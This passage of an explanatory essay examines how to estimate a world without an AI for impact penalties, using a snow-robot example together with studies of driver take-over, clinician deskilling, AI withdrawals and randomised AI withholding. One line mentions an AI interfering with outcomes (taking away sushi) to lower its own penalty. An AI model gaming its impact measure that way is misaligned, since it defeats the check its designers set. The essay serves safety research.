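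Designers can avoid most of this by comparing frequencies instead of single outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) does so for a set of test levels built on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create new life at random. After the agent has finished, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps, does the same for a board on which the agent never acted, and compares how often each cell was alive on the two boards.

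Two runs without any action differed by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, because even 1,000 boards give only a rough average. The difference shrinks with the square root of the number of boards, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 boards. The method also treats successive moments of one run as if they came from many separate runs. This works on a board where patterns quickly settle or regrow, but if a neighbour happens to move away early in one run, he is missing from the rest of it, and that run no longer represents the others.

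Comparing only frequencies also misses changes that cancel out. At q = 0.5, a robot could lock the neighbour in on every morning when he would have come out and drag him outside on all the others. The penalty would be 0 because he would still be out on half of all mornings, even though the robot had overruled every decision he made. To detect this, designers have to know what he would have done on each particular morning.

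### The same luck in both worlds

If both worlds are simulations, they can use the same random draws. The computer picks one number u between 0 and 1 for the neighbour's decision, and in each world he comes out if u is below his probability of coming out in that world. When the robot is idle in both worlds, that probability is the same in both, so he does the same thing and the penalty is 0.

Sharing draws also helps designers measure small effects. Suppose a remark by the robot raises the chance that the neighbour comes out from 0.50 to 0.55, and they estimate this from 100 pairs of simulated mornings. The variance of their estimate is

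(variance in one world + variance in the other − 2 × covariance) / number of pairs.

With independent draws, the covariance is 0 and the standard error is 0.07, which is larger than the effect. With shared draws, he acts differently only when u falls between 0.50 and 0.55, and the standard error drops to 0.02.

Krakovna tentatively suggested starting both simulations from the same random seed so that they share draws. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this often fails. A seed fixes a list of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a random draw. In their example of a simulated disease, the program uses the first number to infect person 1, the second to set his incubation time, and the third to determine whether person 2 catches the disease. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program has no incubation time to draw, so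 it uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. She may then fall ill in only one of the two simulations, although the vaccine had nothing to do with her.

The same can happen on the street. When the neighbour comes out in the baseline, the program draws a random number to decide how long he shovels, so every later event uses a number one place further along the list. The boy's snowball might then break a window only in the actual world, which would add to the robot's penalty for no good reason.

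Buffalo and colleagues recommend labeling every event and calculating its random number from the seed and the label, so that earlier events can't change the number. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) also matches draws by decision, person and time, and reports that this removes all the noise from misaligned numbers.

Somebody still has to decide which events count as the same in both worlds. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who has an examination at a fixed time, but with a different health worker in each world. If the luck belongs to the appointment, both worlds use the same random number. If it belongs to that patient and that worker, the numbers differ, and designers can compare only averages over many such encounters. Suppose the boy throws his snowball at the robot in one world and at the postman in the other. Whether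 the robot gets a penalty for the window can depend on whether these count as the same throw, with the same luck. According to Buffalo and colleagues, no program can settle such questions automatically.

### Inferring the luck of a real occasion

A real neighbour has no random seed to copy. Designers would have to infer from his actions what sort of morning he was having, and then assume the same sort of morning in the baseline.

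Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, attempt something similar for a mobile phone network. An operator tells a language model in plain words how to set up a base station. The model chooses the settings, and the phone network then delivers data with certain speeds and delays. The operator then asks what would have happened after a different instruction. To answer, the method reuses the language model's random choices, which the system recorded. The system has no record of the random conditions in the phone network, so a neural network estimates them from the speeds and delays that occurred. A simulator then replays the episode with the new instruction and the same estimated conditions.

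In 100 tests, the method's average error was 0.15 for speed and 0.35 for delay. Running the new instruction on the network itself, with new randomness, gave errors of 0.28 and 0.52. The method used only a simplified simulator, but it did better because it used information about the particular occasion. This is good evidence that using the same randomness in both cases improves a comparison of single events.

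The experiment's design limits how far this applies to people, however. The "real" network was itself a detailed simulator, and Farzaneh and colleagues obtained the correct answer by running it again with the new instruction and the same random seed. The experiment therefore tested how well the method recovers luck in a world that does have a seed. If that simulator takes its random numbers from a list in order, changing the number of phones could also shift them in the way Buffalo and colleagues describe. The network contained no bystanders who might notice a change and respond to it. The errors also grew with cruder simulators, and any simulator of a neighbour would be crude.

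The method can also return a set of possible answers, with thresholds chosen so that at least one is usually close to the truth. The researchers chose these thresholds using 150 cases in which they knew the correct answer. Designers can't collect such cases for the neighbour, because nobody can repeat the same morning with the AI idle.

### How errors build up

To predict whether the neighbour clears the path, a model has to predict a chain of smaller things, such as whether he looks out of the window and whether he can find the shovel. If each step carries a 2% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

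1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The chance of an error is only 18% over 10 steps. Simulating five people for 10 steps each also requires 50 predictions, so a short simulation of a busy street can be as error-prone as a long simulation of one person.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If the model is wrong about the neighbour's character, it will tend to repeat the same mistake, so errors cluster and more simulations contain none. But a first error can lead the simulation into a situation for which the model has little data, which makes further errors more likely.

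Not every error affects the penalty either. If the neighbour comes out five minutes earlier than predicted, the path is still clear by eight. Suppose a simulation that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of becoming accurate again at each step. After 50 steps, the probability that it is wrong is about 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2), or 9%. The 64% figure applies to errors with permanent consequences, such as wrongly predicting that he sells his shovel.

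Even a perfect forecast would leave a problem. In chaotic surroundings, a slight movement by a robot eventually changes a great deal, and an accurate model would include all of those changes. Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an AI can foresee details, the more pressure it is therefore under to do nothing. Describing the world more coarsely can help, as when an AI forecasts online sales without modeling each customer. But some chaotic effects, such as a change in the weather, remain visible in a coarse description, and an advanced AI may do better by choosing its own level of detail.

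### When q cancels out

A wrong q has no effect on the penalty if the deviation measure gives equal weight to the path and to the hour the neighbour might have spent shovelling. The robot's impact is 1 − q on the path and q on the hour, so the total is always 1. This holds even for a single morning. If the neighbour would have come out, the robot saved him an hour but made no difference to the path. If he would have stayed in, it cleared a path that would have remained buried but made no difference to his hour. Since the total is 1 either way, the designers don't have to share any random draws.

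But this result holds only if the path and the hour count equally and the designers use the same forecast for both. If the hour counts half as much as the path, the total is 1 − 0.5q, and forecasting 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises the penalty from 0.55 to 0.95. If one model forecasts q as 0.9 for the path and another forecasts 0.2 for the hour, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The deviation measure must also count improvements, not only losses. Krakovna and colleagues describe a family of measures that add up weighted differences in value and can count either all changes or only losses. A clear path and a free hour are improvements, so a measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of 0 for any q. For the drained reservoir, the same measure counts the lost water as 1 − q and ignores the work the staff saved. In that case, q matters as much as before.

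It also doesn't work when someone else might do the job. Suppose that, with probability k, the neighbour wouldn't clear the path but a second robot would. The path is then clear in the baseline with probability q + k, and the total comes to 1 − k. The total no longer depends on q, but the designers now have to predict what the second robot would do.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which looks for the largest change in the probability of any combination of facts, also gives 1 here without any weights. The combination of a clear path and a free hour is certain if the robot works and impossible in a baseline where only the neighbour could shovel. This penalty no longer depends on a doubtful forecast, but because it is always 1, it doesn't reflect how much difference the robot makes to the path. The robot stays in its shed for any reward below 1, however badly people need the path. If the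 designers lower β until the robot goes out, it goes out just as readily when nobody needs the path.

### The average driver and one crash

An AI can compare well with people on average while doing worse on a particular occasion. This happened to Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors.

In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison of its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. National statistics cover only crashes reported to the police, so researchers at the University of Michigan's transport research institute studied the human drivers directly (UMTRI, 2023). Cruise put the human drivers' rate at 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles of driving. According to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, Cruise's cars had 65% fewer collisions and 94% fewer in which Cruise judged them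 to be the primary contributor.

About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. It had misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The engineering firm Exponent concluded that an "alert and attentive human driver" would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating, according to Carrier Management (2024).

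Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, call this a counterfactual miss, a bad result that wouldn't have occurred if a human had decided. California suspended Cruise's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo see this as one event outweighing a good average. That reading is probably too simple, because a law firm's review also faulted Cruise for its "passive, nontransparent" dealings with regulators (Fortune, 2024).

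The average and the single event don't contradict each other, and they use different human baselines. The average includes tired and distracted drivers, while Exponent imagined an attentive one. Hindsight also makes people too sure that a human would have done better. Lehner and Yeo describe a lawsuit over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The defence argued that the cancer was visible only to someone who already knew where to look, but the patient won more than $800,000.

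Lehner and Yeo also give an invented example in which an average hides individual losses. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. Doctors working alone find 145 of these cancers, and doctors using an AI find 160. The net gain of 15 is the 25 cancers that doctors find only because of the AI minus the 10 that they miss only because of it. Lehner and Yeo assume that a review would uncover 80% of those misses but only 1% of the extra finds. People who judge the AI by known cases would then hear of eight patients it harmed and probably none it helped.

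An impact penalty based on averages would count a change of 15 in these diagnoses, while one based on individual patients would count 35, or 10 if it counted only losses. Designers who want to protect people from harm would want to count the 10, but they would have to know what each doctor would have concluded without the AI. Lehner and Yeo point out that a doctor who has seen the AI's answer can't forget it and judge the same image again from scratch.

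## What people do when an automated system stops

A doctor can't forget an AI's answer once she has seen it, but she sometimes has to work when the AI is off. These stoppages are the closest designers can get to observing q. They rarely happen at random, so they can be misleading, but they show how people behave without a machine they had come to rely on. That behaviour depends a good deal on how suddenly the machine stopped and how long people had used it.

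### The first few seconds

Most of the evidence on sudden stops comes from cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. In each experiment, a car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over or met a hazard that required the driver to step in. Take-over time is the time from that request or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

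The experiments produced 520 average times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

A car that stops steering mid-journey is idle for a moment, as in a stepwise baseline. If a time step lasts half a second, hardly any driver will have reacted before it ends, so q is close to 0. In a ten-second rollout, most drivers who react at all will have taken over. The baseline for the car on the winding road may therefore contain either a wreck or a driver steering round the bend, depending on how soon the bend comes.

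Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance matters. The first row of this table is their reference case, and each of the other rows changes one circumstance.

| Situation | Estimated average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Urgent hazard, audible warning, driver looking at something else but holding nothing | 2.15 |
| The driver is supposed to be watching the road | 1.62 |
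| The driver has no visual task such as reading | 1.95 |
| The driver has to allow for other traffic | 2.58 |
| There is no audible warning | 2.66 |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 |
| The situation isn't urgent | 3.43 |

Urgency makes the largest difference. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats, so the measured time depends on how quickly they want to act as well as how quickly they can. Similarly, if the neighbour takes an hour to come out to the snowy path when nobody needs it before ten, he may still be able to come out within five minutes when people need it by eight.

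Drivers also reacted about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the averages include drivers who had already practised. Someone whose car has never failed before is probably slower than these averages.

These averages can't be turned directly into a takeover probability, because they leave out drivers who never reacted. A designer needs to estimate three things:

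q = P(the person reacts) × P(in time, if they react) × P(well enough, if in time).

If these are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90, then q is about 0.84, even though 98% of the drivers who reacted did so in time. Take-over times help estimate only the second factor. For the third, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

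Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. People may feel less danger in a simulator and so react more slowly than they would on a road. An average also gives little information about extreme cases that can cause crashes, such as the rare driver who has fallen asleep.

It isn't clear how attentive drivers are while partial automation is working. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers glanced away from the road much more often, but a designer can't assume that every driver has stopped watching.

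### Doing the job worse after more help

People who take over in time may still do the job badly, especially if the machine had been doing most of it. An automated system can gather information, interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. Eighteen experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, compared systems that did more of these steps with systems that did less. Nine also measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely.

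A higher degree of automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51) and worsen it after a breakdown (average correlation −0.34).

The contrast was sharpest between systems that only interpreted information and systems that also chose what to do. Among the six experiments that compared them, the correlations were 0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure rests on very little data, because not all six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people who still choose each action themselves keep track of what is going on.

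Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of those systems essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a power station or a hospital. The general direction of the effect seems more believable than its size, though even the direction varied between experiments.

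On the snowy street, a robot that only reports the depth of the snow leaves the neighbour to decide when to start and which part to clear first. If the robot instead makes these decisions for years, the neighbour may no longer know which corner freezes or how long the job takes.

A measure that records only whether somebody came out to shovel would miss this. Suppose the neighbour comes out on 90% of mornings when the robot is idle, but clears only 60% of the path by eight. In the baseline, an average of 54% of the path is clear. If the robot always clears the whole path, its impact on the path is 0.46, but a designer who assumed the neighbour also cleared the whole path would calculate 0.1.

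### Three months with an AI that is sometimes off

The clearest example of skilled people working without a familiar AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

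Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to spot growths, then had it on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
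|---|---|---|
| In the three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| In the three months after, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| In the three months after, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors took over every time the AI was off, so there was no need to predict whether they would. But the share of unaided examinations in which they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

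The table also shows that the AI's apparent effect depends on the baseline. Detection with the AI was 2.9 points higher than on days when it was off, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before it was installed. The first comparison uses a baseline in which the AI is idle today, and the second comes closer to one in which it was never built.

Either of these smaller differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that the AI made the centres worse. But a designer would need to choose between the two baselines before judging whether the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such systems, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without AI.

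The 6-point fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with the AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have worked differently. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and the doctors knew when the AI was off.

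The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls. Some of that could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good period is followed by a more typical one. Advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. That is somewhat reassuring about the most serious growths, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each image for growths and more on making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. This shift becomes dangerous if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

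Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried about trainees. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI was helping, and infer that such doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. Replying to these letters, Budzyń and two colleagues say that they designed their own study to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials can show whether the effect is real.

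van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. A hospital that did this would also be collecting the observations that an impact penalty needs. They would describe doctors who know that the AI will soon be back, however, and those doctors may behave differently once it has gone for good.

### After the AI has gone

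A Norwegian trial examined that second situation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked without an AI, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

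| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, because the doctors with the lowest rates performed few of the final examinations.

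The Norwegian results may lack significance only because the study was too small, but they still give some indication of the size of any loss. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.70 times their earlier level. In Norway, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although these ratios don't allow for differences between patients, and the two studies counted different growths and used different AI systems.

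Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because one stoppage was temporary and the other permanent. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days and with it on others, so its influence on their habits was recent. If the effect fades after the AI is gone for good, both results could be right. Unaided performance would drop while people alternate between working with and without the AI, then recover once they always work without it.

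This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. On average, inexperienced doctors entered the last phase almost two years after their first examination in the trial, so they could have improved through ordinary practice. Some of them performed very few examinations in that phase. Results also varied a lot between doctors. Of the six experienced doctors, three had lower rates after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, and three had higher rates. Similarly, a designer who wants q for one particular neighbour can't assume that an average applies to that neighbour.

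Using an AI while learning might improve later unaided work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with an AI detection system later did better on quality measures. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so individual differences could account for much of the result.

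An experiment with school pupils suggests that how well people do after losing an AI tool depends on the tool's design. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school either an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI while they practised mathematics. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. All pupils then sat an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hint-giving one scored about the same.

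Unlike the doctors, these pupils lost help with something they had never fully learned. The group without AI also shows what they could have done if nobody had given them a chatbot. Most stoppages lack this comparison.

The effect of lost skill on the penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose the neighbour would clear the path on 90% of mornings if he had never had a robot, but only on 60% after relying on one for three winters. If the robot clears the path this morning, its impact on the path is 0.4 with a stepwise baseline and a rollout. With an inaction baseline that starts before the first winter, he never lost the habit, so the impact is 0.1.

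The inaction baseline can penalize the robot for the neighbour's lost skill, because he is less capable than he would have been if the robot had stayed idle. It can do so only if the deviation measure covers what he is able to do. With a stepwise baseline, both worlds start from his present ability, so the penalty can miss a loss that builds up a little each morning.

### Waiting, going round the block or switching

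People who lose access to an AI may still find ways to use one. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the code that about 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

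These programmers had used ChatGPT for only a few months and had little warning that they would lose it. Some of them probably recovered quickly by finding a way back to it rather than by learning to work without it. In the snow example, this would correspond to a restart by the owner rather than a takeover by the neighbour. In that case, a designer who used the recovered output to estimate q for unaided programmers would set it too high.

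*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger analysis by the same two economists, used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result, a large fall followed by a recovery, is therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast. Both analyses cover a ban in one country, while colleagues and competitors elsewhere kept the service.

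When a company withdraws a single AI model, people can often switch to another immediately. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 could do most of the same work, but many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and demanded it back. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

This episode is weak evidence of how people cope without AI, and the users who complained may not have been typical. But it shows that people can notice a loss even when the task still gets done. If the deviation measure covers only whether somebody's email gets written, GPT-4o had almost no impact on it, since GPT-5 would have written the email. To detect a larger impact, the measure would have to include the user's relationship with the particular model. The company's reaction also matters for a long baseline, because complaints can lead the company to bring back an AI that the baseline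 assumes is idle.

### When several people could step in

In the examples so far, each driver or doctor knew that the job was theirs. But neighbours on a shared street may each expect somebody else to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students join a discussion over an intercom. One of the other participants, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

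These figures are one person's chance of helping, while q for a shared path is the chance that anybody helps. If each listener decides independently, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − 0.38² = 0.86 with two listeners and 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84 with five. The victim's chance of getting help would be about the same with one, two or five listeners, even though each person helps much less often in the larger group.

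The calculation is only a rough guide, since each group contained just one real participant and people who can watch each other don't decide independently. But it shows two ways a designer could get q wrong. Applying the 85% figure to each of five neighbours would make the designer almost certain that somebody would come out, while using the 31% figure for the whole street would greatly underestimate the chance that anyone would.

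Recordings of real conflicts are more encouraging. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2019) analysed CCTV footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. These bystanders could see the dispute and each other, whereas the students could only hear a voice and imagine how the other listeners were reacting.

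The street recordings are probably the better guide for an emergency in plain view. They are less useful for predicting whether people would clear a snowy path, because the snow can wait and people can show disapproval without shoveling. The researchers also counted small acts, such as a calming gesture, as interventions, and an equally small effort wouldn't clear much snow.

Neither study involved a machine that had been handling the problem. A broken robot has an owner, and neighbours may assume that the owner is already dealing with it. They would have less reason to assume this if nobody had ever built a robot, so even the number of people willing to help can depend on whether the robot broke or never existed.

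### Putting a value on q

A single average for "people without the AI" would mix all these situations together. The designers can instead estimate separately whether the neighbour tries, whether he finishes in time, and whether another machine does the job. Suppose they arrive at these figures for the snow robot:

| When and how the robot stopped | He tries | He finishes by eight, if he tries | Another machine clears the path instead | q |
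|---|---|---|---|---|
| At five to eight, without warning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Overnight, without warning | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Overnight, with a day's notice | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| A month ago | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

In each row, q is the product of the first two probabilities plus the chance that another machine does the work. After a month, the neighbour is less likely to try than with a day's notice, but q is higher because he may have bought or hired a replacement.

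These numbers are invented, and the research gives no way to calculate them for a particular street, though it does support treating them as different. With the usual reward of 0.5 and β of 1, the robot stays in its shed if the baseline is either of the stops without warning, and goes out if it is either of the other two. Assuming only that somebody told the neighbour the day before raises the value of going out from −0.03 to 0.32.

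## Estimating a world without the AI from data the AI has shaped

Designers would normally estimate figures like these from records of past stoppages. More winters with the robot should improve those records, but people's behaviour also changes over that time. The neighbour gets used to the robot, and the robots on a street also affect households that don't own one. Notes from before the robot arrived are out of date, because the neighbour was three years younger then and shovelled every week.

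### Planned and sudden stoppages

Suppose the log contains 100 stoppages. The owner planned 80 of them for servicing and told the neighbour the day before, and he cleared the path on 90% of those mornings. The other 20 were sudden breakdowns, and he cleared it on 30% of them. Pooling all the stoppages gives

q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

If the baseline is a robot that falls idle without warning, the designers should use 0.3. With the usual reward of 0.5 and β of 1, going out is then worth 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, whereas the pooled figure makes it worth 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28. With the pooled figure, the robot would therefore go out when the correct penalty would keep it in.

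The pooled figure can also change even if everyone behaves as before. If a better motor reduces sudden breakdowns to 5% of stoppages, the pooled q rises to 0.87, although the neighbour is no better prepared for a breakdown.

If the log doesn't record why the robot stopped, designers can't separate sudden stoppages from planned ones afterwards. Suppose they know only that 20% of stoppages were sudden and that the neighbour took over in 78% of all cases. He might have taken over on every sudden morning and 72.5% of the planned ones, or on none of the sudden mornings and 97.5% of the planned ones, so q for a sudden stop could be anything from 0 to 1. Writing down why the robot stopped and who knew about it takes almost no effort and is probably the easiest way to improve the estimate.

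### Forecasts that change the neighbour

A prediction is performative if making it, or acting on it, changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning in 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose forecasts of house prices affect what houses sell for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model changes its surroundings and engineers then train the next version on data that reflects those changes.

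An impact penalty can start such a cycle even if nobody publishes the forecast, because the robot acts on it. Suppose q is 0.9 after a winter in which the neighbour did all the shovelling, and 0.3 after a winter in which the robot went out every snowy morning. The designers retrain the model each summer. Their first forecast is 0.9, so the robot's impact looks small and the robot works all winter. The neighbour loses the habit, and the next forecast is 0.3. The robot then stays in its shed, so the neighbour starts shovelling again and the forecast returns to 0.9. Each forecast is accurate for the previous winter but wrong by the end of the following one.

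Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to the model. The neighbour's response is too strong for that result to apply, but an accurate forecast still exists. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, and adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

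The snow example shows how both can be true. Suppose q = 0.9 − 0.6a, where a is the share of snowy mornings on which the robot goes out. If it goes out on a random two-thirds of them, q is 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct, and going out and staying in are equally good for the robot. But the path is clear on only 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.5) = 83% of snowy mornings, compared with 90% if there were no robot.

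### Spillovers to people without the AI

Designers might avoid these problems by studying neighbours who have no robot. This works only if other people's robots don't affect them.

Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on the treatment others receive, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains. The word "spillover" avoids confusion with the other kind of interference, in which an AI takes away the sushi to lower its penalty. In an example from the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers give better nets to a random sample of fishermen. If fish are scarce, everyone else then catches less than before, so comparing the two groups exaggerates how much the nets help.

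Suppose half the households on a street have snow robots, which clear their paths every morning. The other households clear theirs on 80% of mornings, down from 90% before anyone had a robot, because the corner shop has stopped stocking shovels. Comparing the two groups gives the robots an impact of 0.2, but comparing the robot households with a street that never had robots gives 0.1.

Software companies may have a similar problem. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 of them up to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30% more lines of code after they introduced AI agents, but the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%. A programmer who never uses AI may have to wait in the same queue for a reviewer, and would then be slower than in a world without AI.

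No experiment can measure every possible spillover. If each of twenty households either has a robot or doesn't, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible combinations, and researchers can observe the outcome of only one in a single winter. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says the problem is typically impossible to solve without further assumptions about who affects whom. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) says the same of the extreme case in which every outcome depends on everyone's treatment.

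Researchers usually assume that a short summary of the other treatments is enough, and call the rule for calculating it an exposure mapping. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (2024) illustrates one version, the fraction of a unit's neighbours that receive the treatment. If everyone on the street counts as a neighbour, each household has only 40 possible situations, because it either has a robot or doesn't, and between 0 and 19 of the others have one. But this treats all neighbours as interchangeable, and if one man used to clear half the street with his tractor, it matters a lot whether he is the one who bought a robot.

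### Withholding the AI at random

Designers can avoid selection bias in the stoppages by stopping the robot at random. Before each snowy morning they toss a coin, and on tails they keep the robot in its shed. They then count how often the neighbour clears the path on those mornings. Unlike mornings when the robot breaks down, the mornings chosen by coin toss are on average like all other snowy mornings.

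This takes time and inconveniences the people who use the path. If q is 0.3, an estimate from 40 idle mornings has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.07, and the path stays buried on about 28 of them. The neighbour will also notice that the robot has become unreliable and start keeping his boots by the door so that he can clear the path himself. The experiment then estimates q for a robot that is often idle, rather than for a dependable one that fails.

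*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. It paid them $150 an hour to do tasks they wanted to do anyway.

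Each developer first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were listed beforehand, the toss couldn't affect which ones were chosen. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

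Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate is adjusted for this using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty.

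The result is odd because the developers didn't have to use the AI and could have stopped if they noticed the delay. Becker and colleagues think optimism kept the developers using it. The researchers also found that the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large, the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

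Screen recordings showed developers using AI on only 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI.

The baseline here is an AI that developers know in advance will be idle for one task of about two hours and available again for the next. In early 2025 this may have been fairly close to a world without AI coding tools for these developers, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues worried that longer use could weaken people's unaided skills and so make AI look more helpful than it is. The study also casts doubt on asking people what they would do without an AI, because these developers had just worked both with and without AI and still misjudged whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

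### When people refuse to work without it

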